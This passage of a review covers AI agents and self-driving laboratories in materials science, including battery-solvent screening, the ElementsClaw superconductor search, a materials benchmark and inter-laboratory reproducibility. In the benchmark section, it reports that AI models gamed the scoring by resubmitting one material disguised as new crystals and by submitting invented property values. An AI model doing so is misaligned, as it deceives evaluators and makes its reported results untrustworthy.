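Software caused more trouble than the seals. The signals from different hydrogen atoms overlapped, and some shifted during the reaction. The team used a machine-learning program to group the signals by how fast they moved, but its output was too ambiguous to use without a person checking it. The team also wrote a scheduler that returned more often to samples that were changing quickly. This helped, but managing the schedule became another limit. Each reading took several minutes, so the instrument could hardly follow more than ten samples unless only two or three were in their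 fast stage at once.

Gas chromatography gave clearer signals, but its needle pierced the vial's seal at every reading, and air leaked in through the holes. The team put a nitrogen-filled canopy around the instrument, which slowed the leak but didn't stop it. They then had a robot prepare fresh vials in stages, so that no vial had to last through the whole experiment. This gave accurate decay curves, but studying four systems took 160 vials and 500 injections over 50 days.

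Robertson and colleagues point out that chemists would normally consider all of these techniques good. They switched to the plate reader, a device borrowed from biomedical research, because it measures hundreds of small wells in parallel. They lost most of the chemical detail, because a fading colour shows how fast the charged molecules are disappearing but not what they are turning into.

### Leaks, dissolving plastic and dew

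For the first plate tests, the researchers filled the wells in a glovebox (a sealed chamber with built-in gloves), covered them with a thin film and carried the plates to a reader outside. The solutions lost their colour from the top down, so air was evidently passing through the film. The team bought another reader and installed it in a nitrogen-filled glovebox with a liquid-handling robot.

The plates were also a problem, because they are made mainly for water-based biology. One solvent turned a well of a polystyrene plate black almost at once, and a very common battery solvent did the same within ten days. A tougher plastic turned cloudy after ten minutes with two other solvents. That plastic was good enough for the first experiments, which used mostly acetonitrile, but testing the other solvents at full strength required glass-coated plates. Robertson and colleagues warn that these may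 cost too much for a long campaign.

The robot also needed careful adjustment. Some plates had narrow wells holding only 82 microlitres, and once a misaligned robot picked up the whole plate when it went to collect more liquid. The robot had to draw up and release thick salts known as ionic liquids at rates that differed from the usual settings by a factor of ten and also depended on the size of the pipette tip.

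Dew was harder to predict. In one test with acetonitrile, droplets formed on the underside of the seal within two hours and reflected light in ways that distorted the measured colours. Shaking the plates between readings and using round wells instead of square ones both helped, but the most important fix was a new data-processing method that corrected the distorted spectra.

Many of these faults were visible, and a camera system like CRESt's might have flagged some of them earlier. Fixing them was harder, because someone had to find a plate that the solvents would not dissolve, or move the whole experiment into a glovebox. In Argonne National Laboratory's *Inside Argonne's push toward autonomous scientific discovery*, researchers describe rehearsing robot procedures with water or other harmless liquids to catch problems before they become expensive, though a rehearsal with water won't reveal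 that a solvent dissolves the plate.

### Five months or eight years

The finished system ran more than 6,000 experiments in five months. Argonne National Laboratory's *Autonomous discovery-driven Argonne study inspires paradigm shift in battery research* estimates that traditional methods would have taken five to eight years, which implies that the system was about 12 to 19 times faster.

The estimate is plausible if "traditional" means EPR. At 15 combinations every four months, testing each of the study's 188 solvents once would have taken a little over four years. But a chemist with a plate reader and no agent would also have been much faster, so most of the speed-up probably comes from measuring many wells at once.

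It also leaves out the time spent getting the system to work. Robertson and colleagues give durations for individual trials, such as the 50 days of gas chromatography, but no total for integration. If development took six months, the whole project would have lasted 11 months and the speed-up would fall to between five and nine times. Argonne's publicity is inconsistent about whether automation is faster in general. Its feature on the automated laboratories mentions a potential acceleration of tens to hundreds of times, but gives "Not yet" as the answer to whether the system is faster than a human scientist.

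The agent's contribution was smaller. Its acceleration factor over a well-designed random trial was only two to three, and this fell further as the team used up the promising solvents. Robertson and colleagues attribute this to the chemistry, since changing a single atom can make a solvent behave completely differently. Canter gives the example of fluorine, which was often present in the most stable solvents but made acetonitrile much less stable when added to it. Surrogates predict patterns like this poorly.

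Even so, a factor of two or three was worth having here, because someone had to find, buy and purify each solvent that was tested. Rohr and colleagues, by contrast, printed their catalysts in bulk.

### The work that did not speed up

The researchers had to source and prepare about 150 chemicals by hand, which included removing dissolved gases. More than half were not in Argonne's shared inventory, and the researchers often had to order them from small suppliers. They did this on what Robertson and colleagues call "a punishing weekly schedule", and sourcing eventually set the pace of the whole project.

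The totals are consistent with that. Two readers together handling 768 samples a week could have run about 16,700 experiments in five months, but the team ran little more than a third of that number. Some of the gap may be because the second reader arrived later, though even one reader could have run about 8,300.

Faster machines can also create more work for people, who have to replace reagents and plates, check the quality of chemicals, clean equipment and dispose of waste. These jobs grow with the number of experiments. Robertson and colleagues, who say the digital component is "often the easiest part", compare this to the early industrial revolution, when partly mechanised factories needed more unskilled labour to tend the machines.

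In Argonne National Laboratory's *Q&A with chemist Ilya Shkrob on autonomous discovery at Argonne*, Shkrob, a co-author, likewise names logistics as one of the biggest challenges. Another is reliability, because a truly autonomous laboratory would have to run for days without anyone intervening, which he describes as not yet achieved.

People also decided when to stop the search. It was still turning up promising solvents, but each one was so rare and took so much effort that the team judged it no longer worthwhile to continue. Robertson and colleagues note that little has been published on when an autonomous search should end. An agent could in principle make this decision, but it would need information about the value of a find and the cost of the researchers' time.

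### How firm the battery result is

Only three solvents, two fluorinated carbonates and a fluorinated anhydride, clearly outperformed acetonitrile. Robertson told Canter that the team was unsure whether any were viable, because the solvents might not meet other physical or economic requirements.

Argonne treats the shortage of good solvents as its main discovery and as evidence of a fundamental limit on how long charged organic molecules can survive. NMR showed the charged molecules breaking solvent molecules apart, which is a plausible mechanism for such a limit. But the screen used only one kind of charged molecule, and people had excluded some classes of solvent, such as amines, before it began. Argonne's statement that the agent let the team "characterize" 540 solvents by sampling a third of them is also generous, because the other 350 or so have only predictions from a model that had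 trouble with this kind of chemistry. The result is good evidence that better solvents are rare for this molecule, but weaker evidence of a limit for organic flow batteries in general.

### Who did each task

The published accounts don't always identify who carried out a step, so a few entries in this table are inferences, marked "probably".

| Task | CRESt | Argonne |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the goal | People | People |
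| Setting the search space | People probably chose the stock of ingredients; software narrowed the space and redrew it after new results | People listed about 540 solvents and ruled out unsuitable classes |
| Selecting experiments | The agent, with feedback from people | The agent, in stages that people probably designed; people decided when to stop |
| Handling | Robots mixed, heated and tested the samples; people probably restocked them | People bought and degassed the chemicals; a robot filled the plates |
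| Interpretation | Software analysed images and test results; people added comments | Software corrected the spectra and modelled the decay; people worked out the chemistry |
| Repair | Mostly people, with suggestions from cameras and language models | People |
| Validation | People probably ran the test in a working fuel cell | The robot and plate readers retested the better solvents at high concentration; people have yet to establish whether the best three are practical |

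## Language-model agents and the superconductors of 2026

In CRESt, a language model reads papers and results to help a conventional optimiser choose recipes. In ElementsClaw, the language model runs the search. Chinese researchers, including groups at the University of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Renmin University and Alibaba's Damo Academy, presented this agent in April 2026. *Agentic Fusion of Large Atomic and Language Models to Accelerate Superconductor Discovery* (2026) reports that it led them to four new superconductors, materials that lose all electrical resistance below a critical temperature. The highest critical temperature among the four is 6.5 kelvin, or about −267 °C.

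### A language model with four atomic tools

A language model can read papers and plan a search, but it is poorly suited to calculating how a particular arrangement of atoms will behave. ElementsClaw uses Elements, a neural network with a billion parameters, for those calculations. Elements learned from 125 million arrangements of atoms, 85% of them crystals. The team then adapted it for four tasks.

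| Tool | What it predicts | What it learned from |
|---|---|---|
| Elements-T | Critical temperature | 1,227 critical temperatures calculated with DFT, plus related properties |
| Elements-C | Whether a crystal is a superconductor | Labels that a language model extracted from papers |
| Elements-E | Formation energy, from which the agent works out the energy above the hull | DFT energies |
| Elements-G | A crystal structure for a given formula | Crystals from the Materials Project |

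A person types a request, and the language model decides which tools to run. If the request is only a formula, Elements-G proposes a structure and Elements-E checks its stability. To pass, the structure must have a negative formation energy and an energy above the hull below 0.05 eV per atom. The agent then runs the other two tools. It counts the crystal as a likely superconductor if the predicted critical temperature is above 4 kelvin and the classifier's confidence is above 0.5.

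The temperature predictions are less accurate than the publicity suggests. 赵 (2026), in *学者用AI预测超导材料，4种已合成并存在超导性*, an article for China Science Daily, gives the average error as less than 1 kelvin, but that figure (0.98 kelvin) is the error against temperatures calculated with DFT. Against measured temperatures, the team reports an average error of 0.70 in the logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, a typical prediction is wrong by a factor of about two.

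### Learning from the literature

The search began with about 72,000 crystals from two databases. Elements-T predicted a critical temperature above 4 kelvin for 1,524 of them. The language model GPT-5.4 searched papers on each one for evidence that somebody had tested it, and checked that the paper described the same crystal structure, not just the same formula. People verified the positive results. The final tally was 158 known superconductors, 385 known non-superconductors and 981 crystals with no clear evidence.

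GPT-5.4 found between 143 and 145 of the 158 superconductors in a single pass, and 154 across three passes combined. Most of the misses occurred because a paper and a database described the same crystal with different unit cells, and the model did not recognise them as equivalent.

SuperCon3D, a database that links superconductors to their structures, was missing 66 of the 158. The team describes finding these 66 as rediscovery. They include niobium nitride, Nb₃Al and V₃Ga, which physicists have known for decades, so the benefit is a more complete database.

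These labels became the training data for Elements-C. The classifier was right about 307 of 316 crystals in what the team describes as a held-out set. However, that set contains 155 superconductors, and the literature search had found only 158 in total. Unless the team had another source of labels, either the classifier trained on almost no superconductors or the training and test sets overlapped. Overlap seems more likely, and it would make the score a poor guide to how the classifier does on unfamiliar crystals.

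### Who chose where to look

The team published the conversation that led to its first targets. A person asked the agent to run Elements-C on the 981 unresolved crystals, and 314 came out as likely superconductors. The person then asked for a map of the results and for promising combinations of elements. The agent found a region of the map with many high scores and suggested zirconium, which appeared there 37 times, compared with 36 for boron.

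Next, the person asked which element went best with zirconium. The agent answered rhenium, based on the average score of just two compounds, Zr₂VRe₃ and Zr₂₁Re₂₅. The first later turned out not to be a bulk superconductor, and the team didn't try the second because it is known to be difficult to make. Rhenium was still a sensible choice, since several compounds of rhenium with zirconium or hafnium were already known to superconduct.

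The person then gave a series of instructions to filter out known, toxic, radioactive, unstable and hard-to-make materials, which left 53 crystals. Finally, the person asked for the best three that contained zirconium or rhenium. The agent did the calculations and made some of the suggestions, but a person decided what to do at each stage, and people did all the laboratory work. By the usual definition, this was not a closed loop, although the abstract for a conference talk, *ElementsClaw*, presents the work as a general strategy for closed-loop discovery.

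The filter for known superconductors may also have missed a few. The team says nobody had reported the 53 as superconductors, but four of their formulas (BW, NbRu, TaRu and TaBRu) also appear in its list of the 66 rediscovered superconductors. The matching entries could be different crystal forms of the same compounds.

### The four compounds

| Compound | How the team found it | What people decided | Critical temperature (kelvin) |
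|---|---|---|---|
| Hf₂₁Re₂₅ | It was in a database of known crystals, and the agent found no report that it superconducts | The filters, and the limit to zirconium or rhenium compounds | 2.5 |
| HfZrRe₄ | Elements-G generated structures for many ratios of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium | To explore this system, following the agent's ranking | 5.9 |
| Zr₄VRe₇ | GNoME had predicted it, and the agent proposed a different structure with lower energy | To explore zirconium, vanadium and rhenium, following the agent's ranking | 3.5 |
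| Zr₃ScRe₈ | It came from a screen of 2.4 million crystals | To look only for crystals that kept the rhenium framework of the earlier successes | 6.5 |

People made all the samples by arc melting. They pressed metal powders into pellets, melted them with an electric arc on a water-cooled copper plate, and flipped and remelted each ingot at least eight times. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ took the most work because mixing the metals in the compound's own ratio also produced HfRe₂, a known superconductor whose signal could have been mistaken for the target's. The researchers tried five ratios and found that extra hafnium gave a sample more than 95% pure. The only impurity they detected was hafnium, which doesn't superconduct above 0.12 kelvin. This ruled out the obvious known explanation for the superconductivity, a check that Leeman and colleagues had asked of A-Lab.

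The team also made two more mixtures of hafnium, zirconium and rhenium, HfZr₃Re₈ and Hf₃ZrRe₈, which became superconducting at 5.9 and 5.7 kelvin. This brings the total in the supplement to six new superconductors, compared with four in the abstract. Four is the more reasonable number because the extra two are closely related to HfZrRe₄.

An eighth composition, HfZrRe, was made to test the stability predictions. Elements-E placed it more than 0.1 eV per atom above the hull, and it separated into several phases, as predicted. One compound is a small test, but few of the projects described so far included a compound expected to fail.

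### How new they are

The four compounds are "new" in different senses. Hf₂₁Re₂₅ was already a known crystal, so only its superconductivity can be new. The formula HfZrRe₄ is the sum of HfRe₂ and ZrRe₂, both of which the team lists as known superconductors. By formula, Zr₃ScRe₈ is ZrRe₂ with a quarter of the zirconium replaced by scandium, and Zr₄VRe₇ is ZrRe₂ with an eighth of the rhenium replaced by vanadium.

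If the substituted atoms sit at random, these three are solid solutions based on known superconductors. Random placement seems especially likely in HfZrRe₄, because hafnium and zirconium are nearly interchangeable. By Bartel's figure, mixing the two evenly at 2,000 kelvin would lower the free energy by about 0.12 eV per atom on a shared site, or 0.04 eV per atom overall. An ordered crystal would form at this temperature only if its energy were lower by more than that, and the ingots then cool quickly, which leaves little time for the atoms to order.

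XRD should be able to distinguish the ordered structures from disordered ones, because a hafnium atom has 72 electrons and a zirconium atom has 40. The team reports that Rietveld refinement agreed well with the predicted structures, but doesn't describe fitting disordered versions for comparison. All three may be ordered as predicted. If they aren't, the team may still be the first to measure those exact compositions, but it would be much less surprising that they superconduct.

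The magnetic measurements are also uneven. A superconductor expels magnetic fields, so the shielded share of a sample's volume indicates how much of it is superconducting. After correction for the samples' shapes, the six values are 94%, 92%, 57%, 24%, 24% and 3%. A low value can mean that the sample had not finished its transition at the lowest temperature measured, or that a minor impurity is responsible for the superconducting signal.

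This distinction decided the result for Zr₂VRe₃. The agent had given it a critical temperature of 11 kelvin and a confidence of 98.6%. The researchers made the intended crystal, but only a small part of the sample's volume was shielded (the paper gives both 0.3% and about 1%). The weak signal began at 8.5 kelvin, a higher temperature than any of the six successes reached, and the researchers attribute it to a trace of an unidentified impurity. They blame the failure on magnetic vanadium atoms, which can break up the pairs of electrons that carry a supercurrent. That is plausible, although Zr₄VRe₇ also contains vanadium, in half the proportion, and does superconduct.

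The predictions were also too high for other compounds. Elements-T predicted 6.9 kelvin for Hf₂₁Re₂₅ and more than 9 for Zr₃ScRe₈, but the measured values were 2.5 and 6.5.

No outside group appears to have checked whether the four superconductors are new. Yu Rong of Damo Academy told China Science Daily that they are the first to be found by an AI agent and then verified, but members of the same team did the verification. Their low critical temperatures limit practical use, and the team says that Hf₂₁Re₂₅ is not a high-performance material.

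### From 2.4 million crystals to one

The best-known numbers about ElementsClaw are 2.4 million crystals screened, 68,000 candidates and four superconductors. Only one of the four superconductors, Zr₃ScRe₈, came from the 2.4 million crystals. The other three came from the earlier work on zirconium, hafnium and rhenium.

The screen took 28 GPU-hours, or about 24 crystals a second on one GPU. A DFT study of Zr₂VRe₃ alone took about two days.

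It is much harder to say how many of the 68,000 would superconduct. Among the 543 crystals with clear evidence in the literature, 29% of those that Elements-T had selected were superconductors. The share was 72% for predicted temperatures above 15 kelvin and 16% for the lowest predictions. The second filter, Elements-C, should improve on this, but its reliability on new crystals is uncertain. Many of the 68,000 are computed structures that nobody has made, and some may not exist.

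The team says the list expands the known range of superconductors by orders of magnitude, but that compares predictions with a database of about 2,000 measured materials. Testing 50 randomly chosen candidates would give a much better idea of the list's value than seven closely related compounds do. Outsiders could run such a test, since the team has made its predictions for all 2.4 million crystals freely available.

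### Seven models and one plausible recipe

ElementsClaw's candidates were fairly easy to make, because the team had screened for that and because many metals will combine if melted together. Discovered Materials' *Material Discovery Bench*, a test from August 2026, gives language models the harder task of finding new electrical insulators that conduct heat well, for use in stacked chips, where heat is difficult to remove.

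A candidate succeeds if it has a thermal conductivity of at least about 20 watts per metre per kelvin, has a dielectric constant below 10 and is stiff enough. It must also be dynamically stable, meaning that small vibrations don't make the structure collapse. The grader recalculates the thermal properties, and the candidates are checked with DFT. Each run uses 30 to 100 million tokens, the word fragments that language models process.

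All seven models found candidates that passed, more than 500 in total. The models also had to write a recipe for each one. Another language model graded the recipes against criteria written by thin-film experts, who also reviewed its grading. Discovered Materials gives a breakdown for four of the models.

| Model | Materials found per run | Recipes graded | Critically flawed | Worth trying, but unlikely to work | Plausible |
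|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.0 | 80 | 65 | 14 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.4 | 224 | 214 | 10 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 3.0 | – | – | – | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 2.8 | – | – | – | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.0 | 43 | 43 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.7 | 163 | 143 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 1.3 | – | – | – | 0 |

Of the 510 recipes in the breakdown, 91% were critically flawed, usually because they had no reasonable way of forming the intended crystal, and some would have been dangerous to try.

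The choice of stability test probably explains part of the gap between candidates and recipes. A crystal can be dynamically stable and still have much higher energy than a competing mixture. The published criteria set no limit on energy above the hull, so a model could meet them with a structure that has no practical synthesis route. Requiring a low energy above the hull would remove some of these structures, though A-Lab and Toyota both found that even compounds on the hull can be impossible to make.

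Some models also exploited the scoring. In one earlier run, Claude Fable 5 submitted the same material 58 times by describing it with ever larger repeating blocks, which the novelty checker treated as different crystals. Claude Opus 5 did this ten times in one run. MatterGen's novelty check may have failed for a similar reason, though by accident. In another run, Fable 5 made 15 submissions in a row with invented thermal conductivities, although it was told to submit measured values and told that the grader would recalculate them.

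The company, which pitches AI-designed chip materials to investors, said in August that it was trying to make the one candidate with a plausible recipe. EconoTimes' *Discovered Materials Announced $9 Million Seed Round for Chip Research in August* (2026) still reported only one such candidate on 20 October. No laboratory result or score for a newer model appears to have come out since, so the August scores may understate what current models can do.

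### The case against autonomous AI scientists

In *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue that language-model agents are useful collaborators but can't yet do natural science on their own. They exclude mathematics from this claim, where a proof checker can find an error in seconds. In materials science, a synthesis may take months, and somebody then has to interpret the product.

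Their first objection is that people choose the problems and tend to pick ones that are easy to measure. A battery electrolyte has to conduct ions, survive contact with the electrodes and be possible to manufacture, but an agent will optimise whichever of these people specify. The second is that papers leave out failed experiments and practical tricks, so models trained on papers never learn them. Bisht and colleagues cite a 2016 study in which a model trained on unpublished failures chose conditions for making vanadium selenites better than experienced chemists did.

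Third, they argue that training models to give answers people prefer makes the answers more alike. Their last objection is that most tests reward a single correct answer, while research requires changing one's mind as results come in. For evidence they cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and revised a belief after a contradictory result in only 26%. (Two of the critique's authors also worked on that analysis.)

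They tested the third objection themselves. They gave 12 models from four companies the text of 102 papers, 50 on AI for materials and 52 on biology, and asked for new hypotheses that would extend each one. Each model answered ten times. They then measured how similar the embeddings of the answers were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

| Materials hypotheses compared | Average similarity | Effective number of different ideas in ten |
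|---|---|---|
| Same model, same paper | 0.72 | 2.9 |
| Different models, same paper | 0.64 (different companies) | 3.6 |
| Different papers | 0.39 | 6.5 |

The last column is a diversity score:

diversity = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ).

The λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the ten-by-ten similarity table, divided by ten. Ten identical ideas would score 1 and ten unrelated ones would score 10. If every pair had the same similarity s, one λ would be (1 + 9s)/10 and the other nine would be (1 − s)/10. A similarity of 0.72 then gives a score of 3.1, and 0.64 gives 3.8, both close to the published values. The two columns are therefore largely the same evidence.

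Asking ten models instead of one added less than one effective idea per paper. The result was similar for the biology papers, where the number of effective ideas rose from 2.6 to 3.1. A laboratory that consults several models for independent suggestions may get much less variety than it expects.

### What can be said in reply

The experiment didn't compare the models with people. Ten scientists who read the same paper might also propose rather similar extensions, especially if it ends with suggestions for future work. Bisht and colleagues answer the general point that people are biased too by saying that science as a whole corrects individual errors through replication and criticism. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the models' hypotheses are less varied than people's. The experiment also didn't compare models before and after preference training, so it can't show that this training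 makes their hypotheses similar.

The strongest reply is evidence that agents can learn from results. In *Hierarchical Multi-agent Large Language Model Reasoning for Autonomous Functional Materials Discovery*, Rothfarb, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language-model agents control of DFT simulations in two searches involving catalysts. The agents needed up to 90% fewer simulations than trial and error. The researchers report that random sampling and associations between words couldn't explain the agents' choices, which addresses the worry that a model is only repeating what it has read. However, trial and error is an easy standard to beat, and the study involved no laboratory work.

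Bisht and colleagues also say that current agents have no mechanism for feeding physical results back into the models that made the predictions. This is true if they mean retraining the models, but too strong if they mean that agents can't respond to laboratory results at all. The agents in Berkeley's second A-Lab raised the furnace temperature in response to a measurement.

ElementsClaw fits the critics' description of a collaborator, because people chose the problem, guided the search, made the samples and interpreted the failure. ElementsClaw also stayed close to known superconductors, but the filters and the classifier can explain that without preference training.

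It is also difficult to check what agents claim to have found. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems, most of which do computational research. Nine ran a closed loop, but only one, the 2020 materials system CAMEO, had outside validation built into it. CAMEO predates language-model agents. Only 38% of the 24 systems had a reported method for checking novelty. The sample is small, and the reviewers agreed less often about autonomy and novelty than about simpler matters such as whether the code was public.

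### Periodic Labs and Lila Sciences

Two well-funded American companies are building laboratories to supply the missing feedback. Periodic Labs, in Menlo Park, California, was founded by Liam Fedus, who helped create ChatGPT at OpenAI, and Ekin Dogus Cubuk, one of the researchers behind GNoME. It came out of secrecy in 2025 with $300 million in initial funding.

机器之心's *ChatGPT共同创造者Liam Fedus* (2026), a profile in a Chinese technology outlet, describes a plan to combine language models, physical simulations and a high-throughput laboratory. Fedus's reasons are close to the critics' second objection. He says that published experiments are noisy, and that papers omit important details and rarely report failures. Periodic therefore wants to record the purpose, procedure and result of every experiment, including failed ones. It tried having scientists wear cameras, which they disliked, and switched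 to voice notes and uploaded notebooks.

Periodic found that even a small laboratory quickly produced more data than its scientists could interpret. In September 2026 it released Periodic Neon, a model with about a trillion parameters that interprets XRD patterns and was trained partly on the company's own measurements. Neon outperformed OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on a benchmark that Periodic built. Interpreting diffraction patterns was the step that caused A-Lab the most trouble, so a better model would help, especially if it can recognise disorder and flag ambiguous patterns. But Neon is a tool for finding materials, and the profile describes no new material that Periodic has made.

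Lila Sciences, in Massachusetts, aims to make discoveries in medicine as well as materials. The investment firm Flagship Pioneering launched it publicly in March 2025 with $200 million. Lila promised "scientific superintelligence", which it hopes to reach by having AI run automated laboratories. At the launch, the company said its system had already produced new catalysts for making hydrogen and materials for capturing carbon dioxide. To judge those claims, outsiders would need the compositions, the measurements and a comparison with the best existing materials.

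## Whether results repeat in another laboratory

Most of the laboratory results described so far come from a single site, and usually from the people who built the system. They would be more convincing if someone else could reproduce them, which can be checked in three quite different ways.

| Kind of repeat | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The same robot runs the experiment again | Random error | Anything that affects every run, such as a mislabelled ingredient |
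| Another laboratory runs the experiment with its own equipment | Differences in equipment, ingredients and technique | A mistake in a protocol that both laboratories follow |
| Another team analyses the same data | Mistakes in interpretation | Mistakes in the measurements |

Researchers don't use consistent terms for the different ways of repeating a result. *Construction of a Calibration Curve for Lycopene on a Liquid-Handling Platform*, a study of laboratory robots, follows a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences in using "replicability" when each team collects its own data and "reproducibility" only for computation. Many chemists, however, call a result reproducible when a second laboratory can get it.

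Robots are well suited to repeating their own work. *The Importance of Quantitative Trace Analysis in Industry Today* argued in 1988 that a robot is far more consistent than several human analysts. It also said that differences between laboratories were a bigger problem than the spread within one. Some invented numbers show why. Suppose that repeated tests of a catalyst in one laboratory typically vary by 2 units, and that each laboratory's average is typically off by 6. If L laboratories each run n tests, and their errors are unrelated, the typical error of the overall average is

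√(6² / L + 2² / (L × n)).

A single test has a typical error of 6.3. Averaging 100 tests from the same laboratory only reduces this to 6.0, but averaging one test from each of four laboratories reduces it to 3.2. A self-driving laboratory can easily run 100 tests, so its results may look much more certain than they are.

Analysing the same data again is usually the easiest check, and it is how the dispute over A-Lab's products began. Even simple calculations can give different results. *From computational high-throughput screenings to the lab* describes how researchers found it hard to agree on the surface area of a metal–organic framework, a porous crystal that can store gases, even from the same raw measurements. Pouchard, Lin and Van Dam, in *Replicating Machine Learning*, tried to repeat a machine learning analysis of materials and found that the results depended on the computer platform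 and software version.

New measurements vary too. The article on frameworks also describes a check of 211 published measurements of carbon dioxide absorption in 27 frameworks. Only a few were reproducible, and a fifth were outliers unsuitable for drawing conclusions about the materials.

A result can also become widely accepted without anyone repeating it. Tobias and Wahab (2025) gave A-Lab's success rate as 71 to 74% in *Autonomous ‘self-driving’ laboratories* and didn't mention the critique that Leeman and colleagues had published 16 months earlier.

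### One catalyst in four laboratories

In the best recent test of agreement between laboratories, four laboratories studied a rhodium catalyst that turns carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide, a step towards making fuel. They were at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory in California, Stanford University, Pennsylvania State University and the University of California, Santa Barbara. Selin Bac and colleagues published the study in Nature Catalysis on 31 July 2026.

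The researchers wanted data for a model that would predict a catalyst's performance from its formulation, the temperature and the reaction time. Zandonella (2026) explains in *For AI to drive science discoveries, highly reproducible data is key* that such a model could help with questions that are slow to test, such as how a catalyst loses its activity. That loss happens over months or years of use, while most laboratory studies of catalysts last for days.

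No single laboratory could easily produce enough data, so the four ran a round-robin, in which every participant does the same test by an agreed protocol. They measured how much carbon monoxide and how much methane the catalyst produced. Hydrogen can turn carbon dioxide into either:

CO₂ + H₂ → CO + H₂O

CO₂ + 4 H₂ → CH₄ + 2 H₂O.

Methane is the unwanted product here, and making it uses four times as much hydrogen. A useful model would therefore have to predict both how active the catalyst is and which product it favours.

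The four laboratories got different amounts of both gases. Adam Hoffman of SLAC, the study's senior author, called this "a bit of an eye-opener". Neither Zandonella's article nor Stanford University's *Study finds reproducibility is key to AI-driven science* shows whether the amounts differed by a few per cent or several-fold.

The teams then compared their methods and found a handful of causes. One of the biggest was how hard they had shaken or stirred the mixture. Zandonella doesn't say whether they were preparing the catalyst or testing it at the time. Uneven mixing during preparation could have given the laboratories slightly different catalysts. If it happened during testing, the same catalyst could have performed differently, because a reaction slows down when the ingredients don't reach the catalyst quickly enough.

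After the laboratories standardised their methods further, their results "began to look more consistent", in Zandonella's words. This is a fairly modest claim, and Zandonella gives no figure for it. Bac and colleagues recommend more consistent reactor designs, operating protocols and experimental conditions.

Catalyst researchers already knew they had a problem with reproducibility. The US National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy sponsored a meeting on it in 2022, which led to the *Workshop Report on Addressing Rigor and Reproducibility in Thermal, Heterogeneous Catalysis* (2023). Synthetic biologists have had similar trouble. The lycopene paper mentions several comparisons in which participants used identical methods and got markedly different results.

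The round-robin is also a warning about written protocols, because the four laboratories had agreed on theirs in advance and still differed in a detail as ordinary as stirring. A person who learns a technique by watching a colleague may copy the stirring without thinking about it, but a robot in another laboratory will do only what its instructions and hardware specify.

The study is evidence about the data that agents learn from, not the agents themselves, because neither account describes an agent choosing experiments. *Importance of consistent and well-dispersed catalyst datasets for machine learning* (2026) describes a set of methane catalysts that one researcher measured on consistent equipment. A model could learn how composition affected performance from little more than a list of each catalyst's ingredients. Such consistency makes learning easier, but a model trained this way could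 also learn the quirks of one researcher's equipment, which no one could detect from the data alone, so collecting everything in one place isn't necessarily the answer.

### Laser materials from five sites

In an earlier project, published in Science in 2024, Strieth-Kalthoff, Hao and colleagues spread an automated search over several laboratories. They were looking for organic molecules that amplify light, for use in a type of laser that normally relies on inorganic crystals. The Acceleration Consortium, a research network based in Toronto, led the work. Its *Published in the journal Science* (2024) lists the sites as Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka.

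The candidates were molecules assembled from standard building blocks, with more than 150,000 possible combinations. In a campaign of two months, the laboratories made and tested over a thousand and identified 21 top performers. By comparison, researchers had tested only 10 to 20 new materials for these lasers in the previous few decades. (The slides for Hao's talk *Self-Driving towards the Best Organic Laser* (2024) give 190,624 combinations and mention 500 candidates in three months, so they may describe a different stage of the project.)

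The sites shared a planner on a cloud server, which collected the results and chose the next molecules, taking account of what each site could do. The robots could follow recipes written in XDL, a computer language for chemical procedures that isn't tied to one make of machine. The sites also exchanged materials. Chemistry World reports that one site could prepare part of a molecule and ship it to another for further synthesis and analysis.

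Strieth-Kalthoff says in the consortium's article that the planner kept two laboratories from making the same or nearly the same molecule at the same time. This was a sensible way to search because it left more syntheses for testing new molecules, but researchers need duplicates to find out whether two laboratories agree. The campaign therefore wasn't a round-robin, even though it involved more sites than the rhodium study did.

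The team made larger amounts of some of the best molecules in Vancouver and sent them to a laboratory in Japan, where researchers built them into devices. *Tech-Enhanced Synthesis*, a review of automated chemistry, reports that three of the 21 had best-in-class thresholds as thin films. The threshold is the light energy needed before the material starts to amplify light, so lower is better.

Making the best molecules in larger quantities and testing them more realistically is a valuable check, because the best results among a thousand quick measurements will include some that were partly lucky. At least three molecules still worked well, which also shows that recipes and materials can move between sites. The check doesn't measure how closely the sites agree on an ordinary molecule, because the team chose these molecules for their high performance and tested them in a different form. The consortium's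 statement that the system allowed "rapid replication of experimental findings" is better supported for the molecules it followed up than for the other thousand or so.

The two-month figure also excludes most of the project. Alán Aspuru-Guzik, the consortium's director, says in the same article that the project began in 2018 and aimed to cut the time needed to develop a commercial material from 25 years to two and a half. By 2024 the project had taken six years, and commercialisation was still under way.

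### How pooled data can mislead an agent

Models often learn from inconsistent data, so Zandonella goes too far in writing that a computer could not learn from four sets of data with different outcomes. Inconsistent data are more dangerous when the laboratories differ in a way that the data don't record, and when each has tested different materials.

Suppose two laboratories, North and South, are studying an additive that makes a catalyst more active. In both, each extra 1% of additive raises the output by 2 units. North stirs harder, which adds 12 units to every output it measures, but nobody has written this down. North tests the first three catalysts and South tests the others.

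| Additive | Laboratory | Measured output |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | North | 34 |
| 2% | North | 36 |
| 3% | North | 38 |
| 4% | South | 28 |
| 5% | South | 30 |
| 6% | South | 32 |

The output rises with the additive in each laboratory, but the best straight line through all six points falls by about 1.1 units for each 1% of additive. An agent that relies on this line will look for catalysts with as little additive as possible. At 10% additive, the line predicts an output of only 26, whereas South would measure 40 and North 52 if the true trend continued that far.

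An agent that favors uncertain candidates might test the 10% catalyst anyway and discover the mistake, but one that mostly picks the candidates with the best predicted results might never test it. This is an example of the active learning bias that Nair and Foppa describe. *The Statistical Compass* (2026) warns that this kind of bias can make a model trained on a self-driving laboratory's logs seem more general than it is.

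The usual test of a model is to withhold some results and see whether it can predict them. A crude model could learn one average for catalysts with up to 3% additive and another for the rest. It gets the effect of the additive backwards because it has learned which laboratory tested which catalysts, but its predictions are still off by an average of only 2 units when each result is withheld in turn.

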